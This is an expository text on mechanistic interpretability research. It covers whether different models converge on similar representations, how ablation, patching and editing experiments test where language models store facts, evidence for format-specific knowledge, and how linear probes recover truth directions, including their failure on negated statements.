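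*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that some of the apparent similarity between models comes from their size. Measures that compare overall geometry give higher scores to wider networks, even if their activations are random. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 24 layers each give 576 chances of a lucky match, and two with 48 give 2,304.

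Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, then measured how high the scores were by chance. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of models and 1,024 captioned images. Before the correction, a standard measure of overall geometry correlated at 0.86 with the language model's ability; afterwards, the correlation was only 0.45. For shared neighbours, it stayed at about 0.85. They concluded that models' representations become more alike in which things are near each other, but not in how far apart those things are.

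The question is still open. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that correcting for the choice of the best layers can itself make a trend in overall geometry disappear, so Gröger's result doesn't rule out such a trend. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the competing measures differ both in what they compare and in how local the comparison is. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that newer language models continue the original trend if the captions are clean and informative, but that a language model and a vision model remain much less alike than two models of the same type.

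### Carrying a finding from one model to another

This evidence is a good reason to look for similar representations in a new model. If a probe detects the fact about Canberra in one model, researchers can run both models on the same sentences, fit a map from one set of activations to the other, and use the map to translate the probe. In the rotation example, the map would be $R$. They should then test the translated probe on new sentences, since real networks are never exact rotations of each other.

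But similarity between representations doesn't show that two models use them in the same way. A stricter test is model stitching, which *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) recommends for checking whether representations are interchangeable. It connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, usually through a simple trained layer, to see whether the combination still works. Stitching still tests the networks as a whole, though, and two models could agree about a thousand captions even if only one of them had learned the capital of Australia.

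Beliefs pose a further problem. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" are about the same things, so most models probably represent them similarly. Two models could both do this but differ on which sentence they treat as true. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects more generally that similar internal structures are not enough to show that models represent the same thing, because something must also determine what the structures are about.

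The reason models converge also matters. Biologists can learn about human vision from macaques partly because the two species share an ancestor. A model and its fine-tuned version are also related by descent, so a finding about one is quite likely to apply to the other. Separately trained models have no common ancestor, but they usually learn from similar text and images, which may be why they resemble each other. We should expect fewer findings to carry over to a model with very different training data. Colin Klein made a similar point about materials in 2008. Steel and glass can both be brittle, but most discoveries about brittle steel don't apply to brittle glass. Similarly, two models might share a belief, but a discovery about how one revises it might not apply to the other.

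### Several mechanisms in one model

Even a single language model may use several mechanisms for the same task. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe such models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel, from memorised text and crude shortcuts to general algorithms. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the sum at around 92, another computes its last digit, 5, and together they produce 95. When a model completes a sentence about the sport that Michael Jordan plays, one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" by making all sports more likely, and another responds to the name by making basketball more likely.

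They also cite an experiment in which Merullo and colleagues separated the parameters that matter across many inputs from those that matter only for a few. Removing the second group badly damaged the model's ability to recite text and answer factual questions from memory, but had much less effect on logical reasoning and on questions whose answers were in the prompt. This is good evidence that the mixture is not limited to a few well-chosen examples.

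Beckmann and Queloz think the mixture of mechanisms makes models harder to trust, because a bad mechanism can outweigh a good one. For instance, models are less likely to accept a logically valid argument if its premises are absurd. Researchers found a circuit that follows the logic, but other mechanisms that respond to the subject matter outweigh it.

Most of these cases do not confirm Horgan's suggestion that multiple realisation can occur within a single system. Multiple realisation within one model requires at least two mechanisms that could each fill the role without the other. Neither of the mechanisms for adding 36 and 59 gives the answer alone, so they are parts of one realiser.

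A better candidate is the network that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition. In the middle of training, it contained both memorised answers and a circuit that could calculate them, and the researchers measured how well each worked by ablating the other. For sums in the training data, there may have been a period when either alone was enough to give the right answer. The match is still imperfect, since only the circuit could handle sums outside that data. But the example shows that one network can simultaneously contain two quite different ways of getting the same answer.

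The table applies these points to the differences a researcher is most likely to come across.

| Difference between two networks | Is it multiple realisation? | Before carrying a finding across |
|---|---|---|
| Different weights | Not on this evidence alone, since the weights may differ only in the order of the neurons or the choice of coordinates | Compare what the networks compute, and train a new probe |
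| Different basis (the same layer in rotated coordinates) | No | Translate the probe, so that $w$ becomes $Rw$, and test it on new examples |
| Different algorithm | Yes, if both networks fill the same role and the steps that differ are the ones that fill it; at a coarser grain they may count as one algorithm | Repeat the ablation and patching experiments, and expect probes for intermediate steps to fail |
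| Different architecture | Not on this evidence alone, since different architectures can learn the same algorithm | Find out which algorithm each network has learned |

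## Testing whether a fact is stored in one place or several

If the system that stores the fact still answers "Canberra" after a researcher removes some of its neurons, those neurons may have played no role, or other parts may have compensated for their loss. Removing one component at a time can't distinguish these explanations.

### Two pathways that each suffice

Take a network with two pathways, A and B, that both respond to questions about Australia's capital. When such a question arrives, A outputs $a = 1$ and B outputs $b = 1$. Two neurons in the next layer combine these into

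$s = \max(0, a + b) - \max(0, a + b - 1)$,

and the network gives "Canberra" a score of $4s$. "Sydney" always scores 2, and the network gives the answer with the higher score.

| Pathways still working | $s$ | Score for "Canberra" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 − 1 = 1 | 4 | Canberra |
| Only A | 1 − 0 = 1 | 4 | Canberra |
| Only B | 1 − 0 = 1 | 4 | Canberra |
| Neither | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | Sydney |

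Removing both pathways makes the answer disappear, but removing either one alone leaves both the answer and the score unchanged. A researcher who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

Patching gives the opposite impression. If we replace "Australia" in the question with a meaningless placeholder, both pathways output zero and the network answers "Sydney". Restoring either $a$ or $b$ to 1 brings "Canberra" back. Either pathway is therefore sufficient for the answer, so neither is necessary.

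In a real model nobody knows in advance which two components to remove together. A thousand candidates make 499,500 pairs, and testing all of them would still miss a fact with three pathways.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A researcher needs three tests to show that a group of components realises a fact. The table describes these tests for a group that might supply "Canberra".

| Test | Intervention | Result if the group passes | What a failure may mean |
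|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Remove the group and ask for Australia's capital | "Canberra" disappears | The group plays no role, or something else can replace it |
| Sufficiency | Replace "Australia" with a placeholder, then copy in the group's activations from a normal run | "Canberra" comes back | The group is only part of the mechanism |
| Specificity | Repeat both interventions on other questions | Answers about other countries stay the same | The group does a more general job, such as handling all questions about capitals |

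Setting a neuron to zero can give the opposite result from giving it a value from another prompt. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, chose twelve neurons that strongly affected how a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered ten questions about capitals. Each question offered two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting the twelve neurons to zero cut the correct option's lead in score over the wrong one by 27 per cent. Doing the same to twelve random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for rephrased questions and for ten new ones.

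When Yavuz instead gave the twelve neurons the values they had on other questions about capitals, the lead barely changed. The neurons had nearly the same values whatever the question, with a typical activation of about 2.5 and a typical variation of only 0.12. There was no sign that they carried information specific to Paris. Disabling neurons can stop a model from giving an answer even if those neurons don't store the fact.

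The specificity test would have revealed this. A mechanism that supplies one fact shouldn't affect the answers to questions about other facts, although an effect that carries over to new questions is usually a good sign.

### Compensation after ablation

Large language models sometimes behave like the network with two pathways. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, gave 1,209 factual prompts to a model with 7 billion parameters and ablated its attention layers and feed-forward layers one at a time. They compared each layer's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the answer's score, with its total effect, which is how far that score falls when they ablate the layer and let all the later layers respond.

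For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although we might expect it to be at least as large because ablating a layer also deprives later layers of information. A later attention layer often contributed more than usual, and some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these changes made up for about 70 per cent of the loss, so ablating a layer that contributed 10 points would lower the score by only about 3.

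This model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and could have explained why the network learned to compensate for missing parts. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training may occasionally break a component by accident, which would favour networks that can compensate.

Only the extra contribution from attention looks like a second pathway. The feed-forward layers were just suppressing the answer less. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found similar suppression in undamaged models. In five of the seven model families they studied, a layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added, and it cancelled more when that layer had added more. If one layer adds 10 points to an answer's score and the next takes 3 away, ablating the first may lower the score by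 only 7 points, even though the model has no spare copy of the fact.

A second pathway may have been active all along, or it may have taken over only after the ablation. To find out which, a researcher can ablate the first pathway while holding everything after it at its original values. The same remedy helped with Inspector Clouseau's two beliefs. If the score now falls by the full 10 points, the other pathway was not supplying those points before. The researcher can then ablate both pathways to see whether the answer disappears. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, so they could not tell whether the attention layer that took over had its own access to the fact.

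### Contributions that add up

Several mechanisms can contribute to an answer even if none of them is a backup for the others. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found the same combination of mechanisms as in the example of Michael Jordan's sport when the model Pythia-2.8B completed "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads responded to "Colosseum" and raised the scores of Italy, Rome and other things connected with it. Others responded to "country" and raised the scores of Italy, Spain and other countries. A third group did both, and the feed-forward layers also raised the scores of countries in general. Italy scored highest because all of these components raised its score.

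The heads that responded to the subject did so regardless of the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still promoted "basketball". This is a crude way to retrieve a fact, but it works because the heads that promote countries don't also promote "basketball".

Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the score of "yes" if the number is even, and another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3. The network then subtracts 1.5. For 12, the result is 0.5, so the answer is "yes". Removing either circuit would lower the result to −0.5 and change the answer to "no". Since both circuits are necessary and neither is sufficient, they are two parts of one realiser, like the two mechanisms that Claude 3.5 uses to add 36 and 59.

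Components whose contributions add up can look like backups for each other. Suppose that "Canberra" scores 6 points higher than "Sydney", and that two attention heads contribute 3 points each. If these cities are the only possible answers, ablating one head lowers the probability of "Canberra" from 99.8 to 95.3 per cent, and ablating both lowers it to 50 per cent. Each ablation removes exactly 3 points, so neither head compensated for the loss of the other, but a researcher who looked only at the probabilities might think that one had. Researchers should therefore report scores as well as probabilities.

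#### Different neurons that can each change an answer

The same arithmetic helps to explain Yavuz's second experiment. The interpretability company Goodfire had found that removing a group of 18 neurons from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, made it answer a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz wanted to know how much of such a group is needed, so he wrote twenty questions that each take two steps. One was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", which requires getting from the film to Simba and then from Simba to Scar.

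One researcher tested three small models from different families on multi-step questions they could answer. For each question, he chose twelve neurons and replaced their activations with those from a run on the first step alone, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer (Simba in this example) above the correct one. Copying the activations of twelve random neurons never had this effect.

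Yavuz tried all $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets of the twelve neurons. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. For some other questions a single neuron was enough. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

Finding two separate sets of neurons that can each change the model's answer doesn't show that the model stored the fact twice. If "Scar" leads "Simba" by 2.5 points and each of six neurons can shift the scores by 1.5 points towards "Simba", any two of them can change the answer, so there are three separate pairs that can do it. If "Scar" leads by 5 points, it takes four neurons, and any two groups of four out of six must overlap. Yavuz's results fit this pattern quite well. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the lead was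 below 4 points, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was larger. He chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

Disrupting either pathway in the two-pathway network did nothing, but here disrupting either subset was enough to lose the correct answer, which is nearly the opposite of having a backup. Copying in activations from an unrelated two-step question also cut the lead by around 85 to 92 per cent in a typical case, which means much of the effect came from disturbing "Scar" rather than supplying "Simba". Yavuz searched only within twelve chosen neurons at the last token of the prompt, so the model may contain smaller subsets that have the same effect.

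### Redundancy and degeneracy

A model has redundancy if it contains several interchangeable copies of one mechanism. Degeneracy, a term from biology, means that structurally different parts can each do the same job and may also do other jobs. An office with two identical printers has redundancy, while an office with one printer and a fax machine that can also print documents has degeneracy. Removing the fax machine would also leave the office unable to send faxes.

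Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, looked for degeneracy in how models store facts. For a prompt like "The capital of Tanzania is", they first estimated which neurons contributed most to the correct answer, Dodoma. They then searched for pairs of these neurons where suppressing either one alone hardly affected the probability of the answer but suppressing both lowered it a lot. They found such pairs in several models and called them degenerate knowledge neurons.

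Chen and colleagues' test does not fully support calling the neuron pairs degenerate. They say that each neuron in a pair may also store other facts, which would make the pair degenerate rather than redundant. But the conditions they used to select the pairs concern only the original fact, so identical copies would meet them too. They also measured probabilities, so contributions that simply add up could produce the same pattern.

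*Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by the same researchers, reports that suppressing both members of the pairs from their earlier method lowered the probability of the answer in GPT-2 by only 0.9 per cent. Their new method allows groups of any size and takes account of how strongly neurons connect to each other. Suppressing some of the groups it found for a fact lowered the probability by 9 per cent on average, and suppressing all of them lowered it by 56 per cent. This is much better evidence that GPT-2 can express one fact through any of several groups of neurons, though it still doesn't show what else those groups do.

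### Editing a fact somewhere else

Another way to check where a model stores a fact is to edit the suspected location and see whether the model's answer changes. Meng and colleagues did this when they changed the city a model gave for the Eiffel Tower. Their edit worked, which seems to confirm the location they had found by patching.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether patching shows where to edit a fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they used patching to measure how much each layer mattered, then edited individual layers and measured how well the new answer replaced the old. If patching shows where to edit, edits should work best at the layers that mattered most. At layer 6, where researchers usually edit this model, the correlation between the layer's importance and the edit's success was slightly negative (−0.13),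 and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the patching results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

Part of the reason is that edits elsewhere in the model were about as effective. At every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, the edit achieved on average more than 96 per cent of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, and used other editing methods, but patching was never much help in choosing a layer. Their explanation was that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

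A successful edit shows that changing one part of a model can override its old answer, but not that the part stored the fact. Similarly, a bank could change the balance a customer sees by altering its app, even though the balance is stored in a database. Hase and colleagues concluded that patching and editing test different things. They used short English prompts and two fairly small models, so other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

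### Separate mechanisms for separate kinds of question

The experiments so far mostly use one way of asking for a fact. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) asked models for the same fact in several formats. A model might have to complete "The capital city of France is", fill in a blank, answer an open question, choose from four options, pick the option that is *not* the capital, or judge whether a statement is true. If a model works like a database, all of these formats should draw on a single record.

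#### Learning a fact in one format at a time

The first experiment tested 230 facts about capitals, official languages, landmarks, company headquarters and musicians' instruments on 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. Elhelo and colleagues counted a fact as learned in a format once the model's probability for the correct answer, averaged over ten wordings and corrected for guesswork, exceeded 0.6. They counted the model as competent in a format once it had learned at least a quarter of the facts in that format.

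Suppose the model can already handle multiple-choice questions when it first learns to answer an open question about Australia's capital. If both formats use one store, it should now get the multiple-choice question about Australia right too. In general, for a fact $f$ and a format $t$, the prediction is

$E(f,t) \le \max(E(f,\bar{t}),\, E(t))$.

Here $E(f,t)$ is the checkpoint at which the model learns the fact in that format, $E(f,\bar{t})$ is the first checkpoint at which it learns the fact in any other format, and $E(t)$ is the first at which it is competent in that format. Elhelo and colleagues excluded pairs of a fact and a format that could not test the prediction, for example because the model learned the fact in that format first. The prediction failed in 47.9 per cent of the remaining 1,031 pairs, and in 50.3 per cent for a model with 32 billion parameters. When they changed the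 threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 or 0.8, the failure rate stayed near half for the smaller model, but for the larger model it fell to 33.5 per cent at 0.8.

A single store could still produce many of these failures. A model that is only just competent in a format may get up to three quarters of the facts wrong in it, and each one it has already learned in another format counts as a failure of the prediction. Facts may also differ in how strongly they are stored. People often recognise a name they couldn't have recalled, and a weakly stored fact might be enough to choose between four cities but not to name one. The results fit this, because facts the model could produce in its own words carried over to other formats on time in 40 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the formats. For facts learned by choosing between options, the range was only 3 to 42 per cent, excluding true-or-false questions,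 which the model learned to handle very late.

A statistical test in the same paper has a similar weakness. Elhelo and colleagues reasoned that if a fact has one store, the logarithm of the model's probability for an answer should be the sum of one number for the fact and another for the format. They found that this did not hold at any checkpoint. But if a fact in a single store became stronger, the answer's probability might rise from 2 to 50 per cent in a hard format and from 50 to 98 per cent in an easy one. The logarithm would then rise much more in the hard format, even though only one store had changed.

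#### Searching for the components

The second experiment looked inside four other models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The method comes from *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (2023), which trained masks to suppress chosen facts without damaging the rest of what a model can do. A mask here is a list with an entry for every attention head and every neuron, saying whether to select it. For each fact in each format, Elhelo and colleagues trained a mask to make this total as small as possible:

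$L = L_{\text{nec}} + L_{\text{suff}} + L_{\text{spec}} + 10\,L_{\text{spar}}$.

- $L_{\text{nec}}$ measures necessity. It is the squared difference between the probability of the correct answer after removing the selected components and the probability expected from guessing (0 for open questions, 0.25 for four options).
- $L_{\text{suff}}$ measures sufficiency. The researchers replace "France" with letters such as "xx", copy in the selected components' activations from the normal run, and take the squared difference between the resulting probability and the original one.
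- $L_{\text{spec}}$ measures how much either intervention affects other facts in the same format and the same fact in other formats.
- $L_{\text{spar}}$ is the share of attention heads plus the share of neurons that the mask selects, so smaller selections do better.

The searches found components that mainly affected one fact in one format. For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing these components lowered accuracy on the target fact and format by 29 to 89 per cent, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8 per cent. Copying the components' activations into the corrupted prompt recovered 69 to 102 per cent of the lost accuracy. The other models gave similar results, although some removals in the largest one lowered accuracy by only 10 per cent.

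Elhelo and colleagues normally excluded components already selected for one format from the mask for another. When they lifted this restriction, only about 5 per cent of the neurons selected for either of two formats were selected for both. That is more than ten times the overlap between random sets, so the formats may share a small core of neurons.

A search through so many components might find separate sets even in a model that doesn't organise facts by format. Elhelo and colleagues respond that they tested the masks on wordings and facts not used in training, which rules out masks that work only for particular prompts. It would also help to run the same search on two arbitrary groups of open questions about one fact. If it found separate components just as easily, the separation between formats would be weaker evidence that the model organises facts by format.

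#### Answering step by step

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Elhelo and colleagues suspected that these steps let the model retrieve a fact using components it normally uses for other formats. They tested this by combining chain-of-thought with the removals from the previous experiment.

On questions about which country a landmark is in, removing a format's own components lowered Gemma-2-9B's accuracy by 20 to 72 per cent when it answered directly, but by 12 to 30 per cent when it reasoned first. Another test removed components belonging to other formats, using for each fact the set whose removal did the most harm. Direct accuracy fell by at most 8 per cent, and accuracy with reasoning fell by 11 to 31 per cent.

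We would expect this if reasoning draws on components used for several formats. A model facing a multiple-choice question might first write "The landmark is in Egypt", using the components it uses for open questions, then look for Egypt among the options. The last step is rather like what the copying system does. However, a longer answer also gives any damage more chances to cause an error, so it would be useful to compare these results with the effect of removing the same number of random components.

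A developer who wants a model to forget a dangerous fact might remove its ability to answer open questions about that fact, confirm that it no longer answers them, and miss that the model can still work out the answer step by step.

#### Separate stores or separate routes

Elhelo and colleagues argue against the view that a model stores a fact once and reads it differently for each format. If it did, removing that store should damage the fact in every format, and removing the way it reads facts for one format should damage every fact in that format. Removing the components they found had neither effect.

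But their search was unlikely to find a shared store. $L_{\text{spec}}$ penalises any component whose removal harms recall of the fact in other formats, so the search tends to leave a shared store out of every mask. The masks would therefore look much the same whether or not a shared store existed.

A route could also serve just one fact in one format. For example, a neuron might respond only when a prompt mentions Australia's capital *and* lists numbered options, and then activate a shared store containing "Canberra". Removing this neuron would affect only multiple-choice questions about Australia's capital. Elhelo and colleagues reply that such a route already encodes which fact it serves, so the distinction makes no difference to their conclusion. The route does encode which question someone has asked, but it need not encode the answer. The patching results don't settle the matter either,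 because the copied activations might supply "Canberra", or they might supply only "Australia" and a later shared store might supply "Canberra".

The distinction matters in practice because changing a shared store would change the answer in every format. To look for a shared store, a researcher could change the search to reward masks that damage a fact in *every* format while sparing other facts. If no small set of components did this, a shared store would be much less likely.

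Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, measured how much models could memorise, without searching for components. They trained small models on facts about companies until the models could hold no more. Some facts went from a company to its legal representative, and others from the representative back to the company. If both directions used one store, learning the same facts in both directions should take less room than learning forward facts about some companies and reversed facts about others. The models memorised about the same proportion in both cases, as if each reversed fact were a new one. The models did save room on closely related facts about the same company, such as its type and the code for that type.

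This suggests separate storage for the two directions, at least in small models that learn only lists of facts. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a separate route for every fact would also take up room. Nor does it mean that every new way of asking needs its own store, since Chen and colleagues found neurons that affected the same fact in both English and Chinese. Overall, there is good evidence that models use partly different components for different formats, but much weaker evidence that they store the fact itself several times.

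### Telling the arrangements apart

The table shows what a researcher should see when removing two groups of neurons, A and B, that both seem to supply a fact.

| Arrangement | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Test that distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Answer survives in every format | Answer survives in every format | Answer disappears | Check other facts: losing one copy should not harm them either |
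| Degeneracy | Answer survives in every format | Answer survives in every format | Answer disappears | Check other facts: losing A harms some that B cannot supply, or the reverse |
| Task-specific storage or routes | Answer disappears only in A's format | Answer disappears only in B's format | Answer disappears in both formats | Repeat each removal in every format |
| Contributions that add up | Score falls, and the answer may disappear | Score falls, and the answer may disappear | Score falls by roughly the sum | Measure scores as well as answers |

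Checking other facts can confirm degeneracy but can't rule it out. If removing A harms nothing else, A and B might be copies, or they might be different mechanisms that do only this one job. The researcher would then have to compare how they work, which raises the problem of deciding when two mechanisms are the same.

Task-specific storage is easier to distinguish from redundancy, because the groups of components can't replace each other when the model answers directly. If the components for multiple-choice questions were a spare copy of those for open questions, the model could still answer both kinds of question after either set was removed. But a model could have both arrangements, with several copies of a fact for each format. Elhelo and colleagues did not count how many sets of components could supply a fact within one format. They suggest repeating the search after excluding the components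 already found. If a second set were sufficient for the same fact in the same format, the researcher could remove each set alone and then both together, as in the network with two pathways.

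## Reading belief from a network's activations

A mechanism that supplies "Canberra" may only link two words. Belief involves taking a proposition to be true, so finding beliefs requires finding something inside the network that separates what the network takes to be true from what it takes to be false. Most attempts use linear probes. A probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and if true and false statements separate along it, researchers call it a truth direction.

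### Four conditions on a belief-like representation

We can find out which of two claims a person thinks is more likely by offering them a dollar if the one they choose is true. A language model can't collect the dollar and may not want it, but researchers can inspect and change everything inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose looking for an internal representation of truth, meaning a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false, perhaps with some degree of confidence, where the tag helps determine what the model writes. They give four conditions for calling such a representation belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

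| Condition | What it requires | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The tags are mostly right on subjects where the model should have true beliefs | Count correct readings on settled, unambiguous statements that the probe did not see in training |
| Coherence | The tags fit together logically and don't depend on wording | Compare the readings for a sentence, its negation, its paraphrases and its combinations with other sentences |
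| Uniformity | One way of decoding the tags works for every subject | Train a probe on one subject and test it on others |
| Use | The model uses the tags as beliefs when it works out what to write | Change a tag and check whether the output changes as it would if the belief had changed |

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though beliefs can be false, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why models do so well and because interpretation has to begin by assuming that some beliefs are true. Someone learning an unknown language, for example, first assumes that its speakers are right about whether it is raining, not about monetary policy. The drawback is that the test statements have to be uncontroversial, and on such statements a probe that detects "true and easy to verify online" gives the same readings as one that detects truth.

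Researchers can test coherence without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model that is 30 per cent confident that the number is even should be 70 per cent confident that it is odd. Coherence alone is too weak to identify beliefs, though, because a representation of what is true in a consistent imaginary world would be just as coherent.

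To illustrate their use criterion, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. It recommends the umbrella. The researcher then shifts the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and the model recommends the newspaper. This change would be good evidence that the representation guides the model's advice. The test is difficult to apply because a belief's effects depend on the system's goals. A model trying to deceive someone also does better with true beliefs, but it writes different things from an honest model.

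### How early probes failed on negations

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers to use a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones, and the classifiers did so with high accuracy. None of their statements contained a negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. Training the classifiers on some other negated sentences did not solve the problem.

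*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) tested whether such probes merely detect likely text, using simple statements and three sizes of the model LLaMA-2. For statements like "The city of Paris is in France", truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that the largest model gave the text. For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. Probes trained to detect likely text did worse than chance on some of the sets where truth and likelihood did not match. By contrast, in the two larger models, probes trained to detect truth in comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were over 95 per cent accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. The larger models therefore seem to represent something more general than likelihood.

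They also found that true and false statements about cities separated along one line, and the negated versions along another, roughly at right angles to the first. A probe trained on both kinds of statement generalised better.

Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the model uses the truth directions that probes find. They showed it a statement about a Spanish word, followed by "This statement is:", and shifted its activations along one of these directions. They scored the shift 0 if it had no effect and 1 if it made the model label false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones, or the reverse. One direction ran from the average activations for false statements about cities to the average for true ones, including negated statements. In the model with 13 billion parameters, it scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for turning true into false. A standard classifier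 trained on the same statements found a direction that scored only 0.33 and 0.52. The two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model uses the direction it finds.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negations by splitting the truth signal in two. A *general* truth direction points from false to true for every statement. A *polarity-sensitive* direction does the same for affirmative statements, but negated statements reverse it, so that the false ones lie where the true ones should be. They approximated the activations for a statement as

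$a = \mu + T\,t_G + TP\,t_P$,

where $\mu$ is the average for the topic, $t_G$ is the general direction and $t_P$ the polarity-sensitive one. $T$ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $P$ is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. They found this pattern in models from the LLaMA and Gemma families, and a classifier based on it was 94 per cent accurate on simple statements. The general direction also worked for statements joined by "and" or "or", which had played no part in finding it.

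### An example in two dimensions

Suppose that a network has only two activations, and that they are $(T, 2TP)$.

| Statement | $T$ | $P$ | Activations | Score from probe (1, 2) | Score from probe (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

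A probe with weights (1, 2) gives the score

$T + 2 \times 2TP = T(1 + 4P)$,

which is $5T$ for affirmative statements and $-3T$ for negated ones. It classifies every affirmative statement correctly, by a wide margin, and every negated statement wrongly. The probe (1, 0) scores $T$ on both and is always right.

Training on affirmative statements alone gives the wrong probe. The average true statement is then at (1, 2) and the average false one at (−1, −2), so the line between them runs along (1, 2). Adding an equal number of negated statements fixes this, because the second activation cancels out in the averages. They become (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the line between them gives the right probe.

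Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured the reversal in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, using AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means the order is always reversed. A direction fitted to affirmative statements scored 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction scored 0.954 on the negated statements.

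The number 2 in the example stands for how strong the polarity-sensitive part is compared with the general part. If we replace it with $k$, true affirmative statements lie along $(1, k)$ and true negated ones along $(1, -k)$. The cosine of the angle between these directions is

$\frac{1 - k^2}{1 + k^2}$.

When $k$ is large, the two directions are nearly opposite, with a cosine close to −1. At $k = 1$ they are at right angles, and a probe trained on affirmative statements does no better than chance on negated ones. When $k$ is close to 0, the directions almost coincide and the same probe works for both kinds of statement.

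### Layers, tasks and instructions

A real network can pass through all of these stages while it processes one sentence. Marks and Tegmark found that the directions for statements about cities and for their negations went from opposite to perpendicular to aligned over the layers of a single model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, studied this more systematically, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They trained a separate probe at every layer for each of nine tasks. On simple statements about cities, the probes were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10 they misclassified nearly all the negated statements, and they started to get them right only in the middle layers.

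At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38 per cent of the variation connected with truth, and the general direction about 10 per cent. In the example's terms, $k$ was close to 2. At layer 12, each explained about 33 per cent, so $k$ was close to 1, and in later layers the general direction explained more than the polarity-sensitive one. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12 of a closely related model. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional pattern is a stage in the model's processing and not a permanent feature of how it represents truth.

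The best layer also depends on the task. Truth became readable early for simple facts, but much later for arithmetic and for statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." At layer 25, a probe trained on similar statements listing two cities scored an AUROC of 0.57 on those listing five, while a probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82. The activations therefore contained some information about the longer lists that the first probe missed.

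Poulis and colleagues did not check which statements the model itself could classify as true or false. This matters most for harder sums like (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13, where even a probe trained on such sums can do badly. If the model can't do the sum without writing out the steps, there is no belief for a probe to find, and the probe's failure is no evidence that the model encodes truth differently in arithmetic.

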